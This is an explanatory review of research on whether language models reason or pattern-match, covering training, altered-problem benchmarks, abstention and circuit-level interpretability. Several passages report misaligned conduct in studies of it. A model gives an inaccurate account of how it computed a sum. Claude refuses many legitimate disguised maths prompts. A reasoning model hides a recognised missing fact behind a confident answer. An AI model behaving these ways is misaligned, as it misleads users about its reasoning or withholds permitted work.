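# Pattern matching and judgment in large language models: the evidence on reasoning under ambiguity

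## What do "pattern matching" and "judgment" mean when said of a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and so do programs that write software or search the web for a user. Developers build a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until it predicts a huge collection of existing text well. They then train it further on how to answer. These models can solve some problems that defeat most experts, but they sometimes give confident answers to questions that have no answer.

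Critics who say that a language model "only matches patterns" mean that it answers a question based on its resemblance to other questions in the training text. People who credit a model with "judgment" claim that it can tell a good answer from a bad one, or a sound question from a flawed one. Writers use both terms loosely, often as insult or praise. Defining them precisely requires some knowledge of how developers train a model.

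### Next-token prediction

Models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Next-token prediction is the training task of assigning probabilities to the next token, given the text so far. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives "I really like", and the training program looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The program does the same for the other tokens. With made-up probabilities:

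| Text so far | Actual next token | Probability the model gave it | Negative natural log |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| I really | like | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.10 | 2.30 |

The last column is close to zero when the model assigned the actual token a probability near 1, and large when it assigned a low probability. The average, here 2.23, is the loss, and training adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. If an adjustment raises the probability of "chocolate" from 0.10 to 0.40, the loss drops to 1.77. Multiplying the three original probabilities gives 0.00125, the model's probability for the whole continuation. The formal definition in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) is based on that product. Lowering the loss is the same goal as making the training text as a whole more probable.

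To generate text, a program repeatedly picks a token according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model always predicts from real text during training, but in use it also predicts from its own output, so an early mistake becomes part of the text it uses to predict everything after it.

The loss does not depend on whether a sentence is true. A model will assign a high probability to a false sentence that many people have written, and may assign a low one to a true sentence that nobody has written. This matters to the dispute because most of a model's ability still comes from prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes the other methods of modern AI as mostly ways of harnessing a predictor trained on a very large body of data.

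### Post-training

Post-training is the training after next-token prediction that shapes how a model answers. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models decline to answer when they should, describes the usual order of the stages. Developers first train the model to imitate example answers, which rewards resemblance to a good demonstration. They then use human feedback, in which people compare answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. This rewards correctness only to the extent that the raters can detect it.

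More recently, developers have added a verifiable reward, which the model receives when an automatic check finds its final answer correct. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare a number with the known solution or run code against tests. The method underlies reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Reasoning effort is the amount of intermediate text a model may produce, and users can often adjust it.

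Raschka says that initial training gives a model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that the company's post-training teaches models to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless. So "it just predicts the next token" is a fair description of how a finished model produces text but a poor one of what its developers trained it to do.

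It is less clear whether developers trained the model to have judgment. The simplest check gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" earns the same as a wrong guess. Guessing therefore never lowers the reward, and sometimes raises it. A developer can also reward admissions of ignorance, but has to choose to do so and include training questions for which an admission is the right reply.

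### What the training task leaves open

The same prediction task can require reasoning or only copying, depending on the text. For example, a model might have to predict the last line of a correct proof in its training text. If that line restates the theorem from the top of the page, the model can copy it. But if the line is "so the remaining root is 7", and no other text contains this equation, a model that reliably gives "7" a high probability must be doing something equivalent to following the algebra.

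*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) proves a formal version of the optimistic half of this idea. For any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, there is some dataset from which even a very simple next-token predictor learns to approximate it. The predictors in the theorem are linear, meaning they only add up weighted inputs. In a single step, such a model cannot work out whether exactly one of two switches is on. It can overcome this limit by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. In an experiment, a fairly small network without the attention layers of modern language models learned to multiply four-digit numbers from worked examples.

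The qualifier "some dataset" matters because the training text has to spell out the intermediate steps, possibly at great length, and most human writing skips them. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) presents the opposing case with a planning task on which the predictor fails even though the test problems come from the same source as its many training examples. The paper attributes the failure to the training method, not the network design. Both results can be true, because suitable text would be enough for the predictor to succeed, but even a large amount of text can be unsuitable.

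Planetary orbits allow a more direct test, because physicists know the correct rule. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated orbits. It accurately predicted the paths of planets, including in solar systems absent from its training data. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, which should be easy for a model that was already using Newton's mechanics. Its force predictions were poor, and they implied a different, nonsensical law of gravitation for each slice of the data.

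*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that much of that result depended on the experiment's set-up, not just on training a network to predict. The earlier experiment had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins without indicating which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues supplied continuous coordinates, added noise during training and varied how many past positions the network could use. When it could use a long history, the network fitted an ellipse through all the past positions and continued the curve, much as Kepler did. When it could use only the most recent positions, it learned to compute with forces. These were small networks trained on toy data, so the results don't show what any commercial model does. They do show that the same prediction task can produce a network that fits curves or one that computes with forces, and that an observer can't tell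 which from its accuracy on the task.

*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) makes a philosophical version of the point. A critic could go further and call language models mere number crunchers, which would be accurate but would leave out that the numbers serve to predict words. The paper argues that calling them just next-token predictors leaves something out in the same way. This argument rules out a quick dismissal of language models, but establishing that a given model reasons requires testing it.

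### Pattern matching, defined by a test

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) defines a shortcut as a rule that is simpler than the intended rule but agrees with it on every training input. No one can therefore use the training data to tell the two rules apart, and a learner that favours simple rules will pick the shortcut. The shortcut fails only on new problems where the two rules give different answers.

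Pattern matching, in the sense that experiments can test, is answering a problem from its resemblance to familiar material, so that changes irrelevant to the problem's logic can change the answer. Suppose all of a model's practice problems had the form "a bus carries 12 passengers and 9 more get on". Adding every number in the text solves all of them. If a new version also mentions that the driver is 50, there are still 21 passengers, and an answer of 71 shows that the model is still adding every number.

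The reverse test changes the problem so that the answer has to change. If 3 people also get off the bus, a model that still replies 21 is reciting. Vafa and colleagues use both kinds of test. Inputs that share the same underlying state should get the same output, and inputs in different states should usually get different ones. They need both because a model that gave the same answer to everything would pass the first.

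Because a language model picks tokens partly at random, it can give different answers to the same question. A tester therefore has to run each wording several times before attributing a different answer to the wording. A model that passes might still fail on a change that nobody has tried. Shortcuts are quick and usually right on familiar problems, but users can't easily tell when a problem is no longer familiar.

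### Judgment as three abilities

Judgment here means assessing whether an answer is correct or whether a question can be answered, and acting on that assessment. Researchers can test it as three separate abilities.

Verification is deciding whether a proposed answer is correct. A tester shows the model a mixture of right and wrong answers and counts how many it classifies correctly. The wrong answers are needed because a model that approves everything would accept every right answer. Confidence is assessed by calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The remaining ability is to recognise a defective question and respond appropriately. Often the right response is abstention, which means not giving a definite answer. The model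 can instead say "I don't know", name what is missing or ask for clarification.

A model can recognise that a question is ambiguous and still not act on it. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Su and Cardie in which models often identified a question as ambiguous when asked directly, yet simply answered it in ordinary use. A model can also appear to show judgment when it is only matching patterns. If it answered every medical question with "I need more information", it would do well on a test made up only of defective questions, so a fair test also includes sound questions that closely resemble the defective ones.

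Questions go wrong in different ways, and the sensible reply differs accordingly:

| Source of the trouble | Example | A sensible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous wording | Who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*? | Ask which film, or answer for each |
| Missing facts | How much of a weight-based drug should my dog get? | Ask for the weight, or give the formula |
| False premise | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? | Point out that he won only one |
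| No settled answer | Who was Jack the Ripper? | Say that nobody knows, and describe the main theories |
| The model's own ignorance | Who won last night's match? | Say so, or look it up |

Kirichenko and colleagues use six categories, which overlap with these. They separate matters of taste from questions with no agreed answer, and they have a separate category for "stale" questions, where events have overtaken the training data. The boundaries between categories are not sharp. An ambiguous question has more than one reasonable reading, each with its own answer, while an underspecified question lacks information needed to settle its answer. The *Jungle Book* question could be called underspecified because it doesn't give the year of the film. But a reply can cover both films, naming Sterling Holloway for 1967 and Scarlett Johansson for 2016, whereas no reply can list a dose for every possible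 dog.

The last row of the table differs from the others because the question has no flaw and the model lacks the knowledge to answer it. Tang and colleagues show that such gaps in knowledge also complicate the first row. They count the correct answers to a question, and separately the correct answers that a particular model can give. A model whose training covered only the 2016 film can give just one, so by their account it faces no ambiguity it could act on. Scoring its reply of "Scarlett Johansson" as bad judgment would penalize it for ignorance. That seems right for such a model, but their count includes only readings that the model can answer. A model might know that there are two films but know the cast of only one, and it could still ask which film the user means.

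### One question, three abilities

Kirichenko and colleagues open with the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone, a steroid, for each kilogram of the dog's body weight. The owner asks how much to give but doesn't mention the weight. A 4 kg dog would need 20 mg and a 30 kg dog 150 mg, so no single number answers the question.

Textbook dosing problems nearly always state a weight, and a model that relies on the resemblance to them may assume one and reply "50 mg", which is correct for a 10 kg dog. A tester could change the dog's name, which should not affect the reply. A subtler change is to call her a Great Dane, which makes 50 mg look far too low but doesn't determine the dose. If the owner adds that she weighs 12 kg, the reply should change to 60 mg, and a model that still asks for the weight has also failed.

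To test verification, the tester presents "50 mg" as someone else's answer and asks whether it is correct. The right verdict is that 50 mg doesn't follow from the information given. If the question includes the 12 kg, the right verdict is that 50 mg is wrong.

The right level of confidence depends on the reply. If one dog in twenty weighs about 10 kg, a model should be about 5% confident in "50 mg" and nearly 100% confident in "5 mg for each kilogram she weighs". A tester can't tell from one question whether a model's confidence is accurate, and has to compare its stated confidence with how often it was right across hundreds of questions.

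A reasoning model might note in its intermediate steps that the weight is unknown, assume 10 kg to finish the calculation, and then tell the owner "Give her 50 mg". It has recognised the problem but not acted on it in the answer the owner reads. Asking for the weight or giving the formula with an example would be better.

### Two earlier uses of the distinction

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, in *Reckoning and Judgment*, the abstract of a talk on the theme of his 2019 book, distinguished judgment from "reckoning", the calculation at which computers excel. He defined judgment as "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" and suited to its situation, and argued that nothing in AI as then conceived came near it. *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, Schrier's 2021 review of the book, stresses the role of having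 a stake. In Smith's view, the systems of the time did not care how their calculations turned out, and more data or computing power would not change that, though he did not rule out that a future artificial system might care.

This requires much more than the three abilities. A model could ask for the missing weight every time and have perfectly calibrated confidence, and Smith could still say that the dog's health meant nothing to it. Test scores can help settle the owner's more practical worry about whether the reply is safe to follow, but they can't refute Smith, because his claim is about what underlies the behaviour.

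The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb define judgment differently. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2018), they define prediction as estimating the state of the world, and judgment as working out how good or bad each action would be in each state. A bank's software may estimate a 10% chance that a card payment is fraudulent. Whether to block the payment depends on how much worse it is to let a fraud through than to embarrass an honest customer, and working that out is judgment. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), they say judgment is exercised when nobody can write the objective of a decision as code.

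Under their scheme, verification and calibration both count as prediction, since each estimates whether something is true. Choosing between answering and asking requires judgment. If a correct dose is worth 1 to the owner, a wrong one -20 and a question back 0, answering is the better choice only when the model is more than about 95% sure. This step is hard to see in a benchmark, because its makers have already decided which questions call for abstention and the model only has to match their decisions.

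Agrawal and colleagues also explicitly assume that only humans can do this part, reasoning that an AI had no way to work out what people value. Training on human feedback is an attempt to give models at least a rough way to do that, which makes the assumption harder to take for granted now than in 2018.

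## Do models still solve a problem when its familiar form is changed?

A high score on a well-known test is weak evidence of reasoning, because the training text may contain the questions and their answers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) estimated how often this could happen with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, by using a program to search the web for 513 of its questions. For 13.8% of them, the results contained much of the question's wording and the right answer. The search would have missed paraphrased copies, so the true share may be higher.

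Researchers try to get around this with altered-problem tests. They change problems in ways that shouldn't affect the solution, as with the bus problem above, and measure how far accuracy falls over many questions.

### One problem in seven versions

The best-known example, from *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), is a problem about a boy picking kiwis. The irrelevant detail in the table below comes from that paper, and the other changes illustrate methods discussed later in this section.

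| What changes | The question | Correct answer | A telling mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. How many does he have? | 190 | |
| Names | Mei picks 44 plums on Friday, and so on | 190 | Any other number |
| Numbers | He picks 31 on Friday, 47 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday | 140 | 190, the old answer |
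| Irrelevant detail | Five of Sunday's kiwis were rather small | 190 | 185 |
| An extra step | He then eats a tenth of them | 171 | 190 |
| Answer options | 146, 185, 218 or "None of the other answers" | "None of the other answers" | 146, which forgets the doubling |
| Disguise | The words run backwards, and the prompt explains how to restore them | 190 | Any other number |

Only the change of names leaves the work unchanged. New numbers can make the arithmetic harder, and the extra step makes the problem harder by design. To choose "None of the other answers", a solver has to rely on its own result enough to reject every number listed. With the disguise, the solver has to decode the problem before starting the mathematics. Lower accuracy on these versions could therefore come from the added work, and much of the dispute over altered-problem tests is about how much of the drop that work explains.

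### New names and numbers

GSM8K is a set of more than 8,000 school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 of these problems into templates and used them to generate 50 versions of the same 100-question test. They tested 25 models, each of which should score about the same on every version. For Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, the best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart.

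Most models also did worse on the variants than on the originals. Gemma2-9B fell from 87% to 79.1% and Microsoft's Phi-2 from 53% to 41.4%, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o stayed at 95%. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the originals had leaked into the training data, and that the models were imitating reasoning steps from that data instead of reasoning logically.

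The statistical evidence for this is weaker than it looks. A model that can solve 85% of such problems will typically score three or four points above or below that on a given set of 100, by chance. Generating 50 variants of each problem doesn't fix this, because variants that share a template aren't independent. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the test on 20 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using an analysis that allowed each template to have its own difficulty. Only 8 models showed a change in accuracy too large to attribute to chance.

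They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, although the original study had tried to keep the ranges similar. Larger numbers accounted for half of the remaining cases. The style of the worked examples at the start of the prompt also mattered. For five of the eight models, the effect was no longer significant under any of four alternative styles.

In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their result would not be significant under the assumptions of another group of critics, though they prefer their own assumptions. There may still be a small drop, which 100 original problems are too few to detect. But the result gives little support to a general claim about language models, especially as GPT-4o's performance hardly changed.

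### Irrelevant details

Adding an irrelevant sentence to a problem lowered accuracy far more. Długosz and colleagues did not re-examine that part of the study. The figures below are percentages of correct answers in the 2024 tests. The last three models are OpenAI's, and o1-mini and o1-preview were early reasoning models.

| Model | New names and numbers | Irrelevant sentence as well |
|---|---|---|
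| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-27B | 88.3 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 |

On the kiwi problem, o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Several models did no better when they first saw eight solved variants of the same problem without the distracting sentence.

Some of the added sentences are less clearly irrelevant than the one about the small kiwis. One problem lists the prices of school supplies and asks what a shopper should pay now, "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The answer is $291, because the listed prices are current. OpenAI's o1-preview wrongly subtracted 10% and answered $261.90. But the word "assuming" signals that what follows should be used, and school problems rarely include a number for no reason. A pupil might well make the same mistake, so part of the drop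 in accuracy may come from following the conventions of word problems too closely.

This weakness has shrunk on school arithmetic. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested some newer models on the same 100 problems. Irrelevant context made scores collapse only for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and not for OpenAI's o4-mini or Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025. The stronger models also handled most rewording and reformatting. The prompts differed from those used in 2024, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

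The drop persists on harder material. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without a red herring. Models that reason by default scored 66.5%, and models with no reasoning mode scored 44.3%. The red herring lowered each kind of model's score by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the paper's conclusion is that reasoning ability gives no protection. This is right in percentage points, but it depends partly on the measure. As a share of what they could otherwise solve, the reasoning models lost at most about 21%, while the others lost at least about 26%.

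*Lost in the Noise* (2026) may partly explain why reasoning doesn't help more. Reasoning models wrote more and became less accurate as distracting passages more closely resembled the question. Longer distractors did not make them write more. The models seem to have used the extra text to examine material that looked useful. Anyone can see that a kiwi's size doesn't affect the count, but dismissing a plausible passage in an economics exam requires some knowledge of economics.

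### Larger puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to *GSM-Symbolic* by Apple researchers, changed the size of a problem instead of its wording. It used four puzzles whose rules stay the same as the puzzles get larger. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for 5 disks, 255 for 8 and 1,023 for 10. Models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the list.

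On small puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models. Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did better on medium puzzles, and on large ones every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had most of their 64,000-token allowance left. Giving them the solution procedure made almost no difference.

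Claude made about 100 correct moves on a 10-disk Tower of Hanoi but only about four in a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the web has few examples of the larger River Crossing puzzles, which would fit the idea that models do better on familiar problems.

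Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that he says Claude Opus mostly wrote. At about 10 tokens a move, the Tower of Hanoi solution for 13 disks needs some 82,000 tokens, more than the models could write. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the study had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran only a few trials.

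Shojaee and colleagues then dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, but their main result doesn't depend on these cases. With 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, long before any limit, and most models failed River Crossing with only three pairs. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the token limit, and suggests that models stop before they have to. That could explain an incomplete list of moves, but not an illegal move. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the Hanoi test with up to 8 disks, and no model ran out of tokens.

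Small error rates add up over a long solution. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve the 8-disk puzzle in about 77% of attempts and the 10-disk puzzle in only 36%. A steep fall in the number of solved puzzles can therefore happen without a sudden breakdown in reasoning. But a constant error rate doesn't fit the results. A first error around move 40 suggests about 97.5% accuracy per move, and at that rate a model would finish the 31 moves for 5 disks less than half the time. Claude nearly always finished them, so it must have made more errors per move on the larger towers, even near the start.

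*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tried to rule out help from memory by labelling 10 disks in random order and telling the models how to find the disk to move at each step. Accuracy still collapsed as more moves were required. Since the models didn't have to discover the procedure, this points to trouble with carrying out a long one. *LEAD* (2026) requires the model to write the state of the puzzle after every move, so a checker can tell whether the model chose the wrong move or lost track of the pieces.

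Lawsen's programs are good evidence that the models knew the procedure for Hanoi, but poor evidence that a model could have worked it out, because the puzzle is a standard programming exercise and its solution is almost certainly in the training data. Apple's paper still supports the claim that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out long procedures in text, even with instructions. That doesn't imply the paper's larger conclusion that such models lack general problem-solving ability, and AI has since proved conjectures whose proofs were not in any training text.

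### New combinations of known rules

Outsiders rarely know what a commercial model has seen in training, so they can't be sure a changed problem is new to it. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoided this difficulty by training small models from scratch on artificial data. A "chain of thought" is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its answer.

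The models transformed strings of letters using two rules. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA. In each problem, the model had to apply both rules in succession, or the same rule twice, and write the intermediate string as well as the answer.

The models got the entire output right every time on combinations from the training data. In one test, the training data included every combination except moving the first letter twice, and the models got 0.01% right on that combination. They wrote the intermediate steps correctly and then gave the wrong final string.

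In another test, models that had learned to apply the two rules in one order had to apply them in reverse. They wrote the steps in the old order every time but still reached the correct answer, because APPLE becomes CCYRN in either order. Checking only the answers would have missed the mistake. The models also failed when the strings had three or five letters instead of the four they had trained on, often adding or dropping letters to make four.

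Zhao and colleagues offer a theorem to support their account. A model's expected error on new problems is at most its error on the training problems, plus 2BΔ, plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. B is the largest possible error on a single problem, and Δ measures how far the new problems differ from the old, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. For a combination that never appears in training, Δ is 1, so the limit is at least 2B, twice the largest possible error. A limit that high is consistent with failure on new combinations but doesn't imply it, so the evidence that models fail on them has to come from the experiments.

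When Zhao and colleagues added examples of the missing combination, amounting to about 0.015% of the data, the models quickly learned it. The researchers take this to mean that the models need similar patterns in training. A more favorable possibility is that the models had already learned the parts, but three combinations were too few for them to generalize to a fourth. Commercial models train on far more varied text. Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B, two ordinary language models, showed similar weaknesses after further training on the letter tasks, but Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure how far a real question lies from a commercial model's training data.

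In one of their examples, a Gemini model worked out that 1776 was a leap year but then said that the United States was founded in a normal year. A journalist tried the same question soon afterwards for The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*, and both GPT-5 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly.

### "None of the other answers"

Changing the numbers works only for problems that have numbers. Researchers at UNED, Spain's distance-learning university, found a change that suits almost any multiple-choice question. They replace the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then becomes correct. A model can no longer pick the option that sounds familiar, and has to reject all the others. In Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, 16 models lost between 10% and 93% of their original accuracy. A preprint,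 Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, gives scores for each model. These are percentages correct on the English MMLU:

| Model | Original options | "None of the other answers" is correct |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89 | 65 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72 | 60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 40 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66 | 9 |

The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1-70B, lost the smallest shares of their accuracy. A model's size was a poor predictor of how much it lost. The average loss was 57% on MMLU and 50% on a private set of Spanish university entrance questions. Sánchez Salido and colleagues see the larger loss on MMLU as a sign of memorisation, though the two exams also differ in subject and difficulty.

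GPT-3.5's 9% is the most informative score, because random guessing among four options would give 25%. A model that had only lost its memorised answers should also score about 25%. GPT-3.5 was avoiding the new option, "none of the above", perhaps because it is seldom correct in real exams. That shortcut is based on how exams are written, so the low score doesn't show that the model knew nothing about the subject.

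Another possibility is that models compare the options and choose the least bad one. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) took questions that models had answered wrongly and asked the models to mark every option that seemed correct. When they marked several, the right option was among them at least 78.9% of the time. A model that works this way will still choose something when the right option is removed. Adding "None of the above" in its place may also make the question worse. An exam-writing guide used in *BenchMarker* (2026) advises against that option, and *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Tam and colleagues reporting that people have trouble with it too.

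In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. They changed 100 questions and had a clinician check whether "None of the other answers" was now correct, which left only 68 for the test. Medical questions often ask for the best next step, and with the best option gone, the second best may still be defensible. The UNED researchers replaced options automatically in more than 13,000 questions, after screening out only those whose wording didn't suit the change. Some of the answers they marked wrong may therefore have been reasonable.

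Even on the 68 checked questions, all six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8% and o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%. The other four, all non-reasoning models, lost between 26 and 38 points. With so few questions, the sizes of the drops are uncertain, and DeepSeek-R1's true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 19 points. The gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models matches the UNED result.

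Newer models do better on a related test. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removed the correct option from 1,118 mathematics questions without replacing it. The prompt warned that a question might have no valid option and set a penalty for choosing an invalid one. The warning makes this test easier than the UNED test, which gave none. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, both from 2025, answered 95.3% and 97.5% of the original questions correctly. With no valid option, GPT-4.1-mini declined to choose 69% of the time and GPT-5-mini 85.6%, so even GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option on about one question in seven.

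### What a drop in accuracy can prove

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) shows how easy it is to misread a drop in accuracy. The benchmark disguises the text of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways, such as reversing the words or interleaving two problems letter by letter. Every prompt explained how to undo the disguise. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro largely kept their accuracy, but Claude 4.6 Opus did not.

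Claude refused to answer many of the disguised prompts, so its lower scores don't establish that it depends on familiar wording. It might have been able to solve the problems it refused. The smaller, open-weight models did attempt the problems, and their scores fell by up to 54% on average. Some of that drop was probably due to trouble decoding the prompts, because models that read text in multi-letter tokens have difficulty unscrambling individual letters.

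Golikov and colleagues also gave models several AIME problems in one prompt, with the original wording. The open-weight models did worse on the last problem than on the same problem alone, so extra work can lower accuracy even when a problem's form is unchanged.

If a model's accuracy drops when a problem's familiar form is changed, its earlier success depended on something besides the problem's logic. People are also sensitive to wording, so a drop alone doesn't distinguish models from human reasoners. Before attributing the drop to pattern matching, a tester has to rule out harder arithmetic, an ambiguous question, a bias against one answer option and a refusal to answer. One way to check for added difficulty is to write new problems that are as hard as the altered ones but don't resemble any well-known problem. If the model does equally badly on those, difficulty is the more likely cause.

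A result with no drop in accuracy is just as hard to interpret. Apple published the *GSM-Symbolic* templates in 2024, and any later model may have trained on them or on similar problems. A model that ignores the detail about small kiwis may have learned to judge relevance, or only that test questions sometimes contain a useless sentence. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) points out that studies with irrelevant sentences largely agree on how models behave but don't identify which part of the model's computation goes wrong. Identifying that part requires examining the model's internal computation.

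## What happens inside a model when it reasons, and do people reason differently?

Researchers study how a model reaches an answer by examining the numbers it computes along the way. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a series of layers that update them. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information from one token's position to another. Anyone with the model's parameters can record all of this activity, but interpreting it is much harder because the numbers have no labels.

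### How researchers test a mechanism

Researchers start by looking for an internal unit, such as an attention head or a recurring pattern in the model's vectors, whose activity correlates with something meaningful, like a mention of Texas. The correlation doesn't show that the model uses the unit to reach its answer, since the unit might only reflect a decision that the model makes elsewhere. To test this, they set the unit's activity to zero or replace it with the activity that a different text produces. If the answer changes in the way they predicted, the unit probably helps produce the answer.

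In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced part of the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised this, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the Texan capital. The researchers trained a second network to imitate part of the model's computation using 30 million "features", many of which are active for a single recognisable concept. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which, together with features for capitals, led to "Austin".

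The researchers then suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", so it does use the intermediate step. They also found that, alongside this two-step inference, the model was using a memorised association that skips Texas.

Addition is a similar mixture. To add 36 and 59, the model runs two calculations in parallel. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other finds the last digit from a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the 1, as taught in school. This explanation was wrong because the model had learned to explain addition from human explanations but had learned to add in some other way.

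The model also looks up the memorised answer when the text calls for that sum without a plus sign. The same feature is active when the model predicts the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which requires adding 36 to a year ending in 9. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

These examples are cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that it gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of the computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that a person needed a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words.

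### Pattern matching as substitution

The circuit work shows what one model does with particular prompts. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, instead study what a learner could achieve by pattern matching alone. They define pattern matching by substitution rather than by a vague idea of resemblance. They call two pieces of text functionally equivalent if the training data contain at least k swaps of one for the other and none of those swaps changes the answer. A pure pattern matcher answers a new question by making these swaps until it reaches a question it has already seen.

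Suppose a learner's entire training data consist of the six answers in this table, each about the state that contains a city:

| Question about the state | Dallas | Houston | Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is its capital? | Austin | Austin | (absent) |
| Which country is it in? | United States | United States | United States |
| What is its nickname? | Lone Star State | (absent) | (absent) |

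Dallas and Houston have the same answer in two rows, so a learner that requires two matches can swap them and correctly give the nickname of Houston's state. Dallas and Chicago match in only one row. A learner that accepts a single match would swap those too, and would say that the capital of Illinois is Austin. A learner that requires two would avoid this mistake but could not answer the question about Chicago. Chang and colleagues call the set of questions a learner can reach by such swaps its coverage. Coverage depends only on the training data and the number of matches required, k, so a tester can work it out before running any model.

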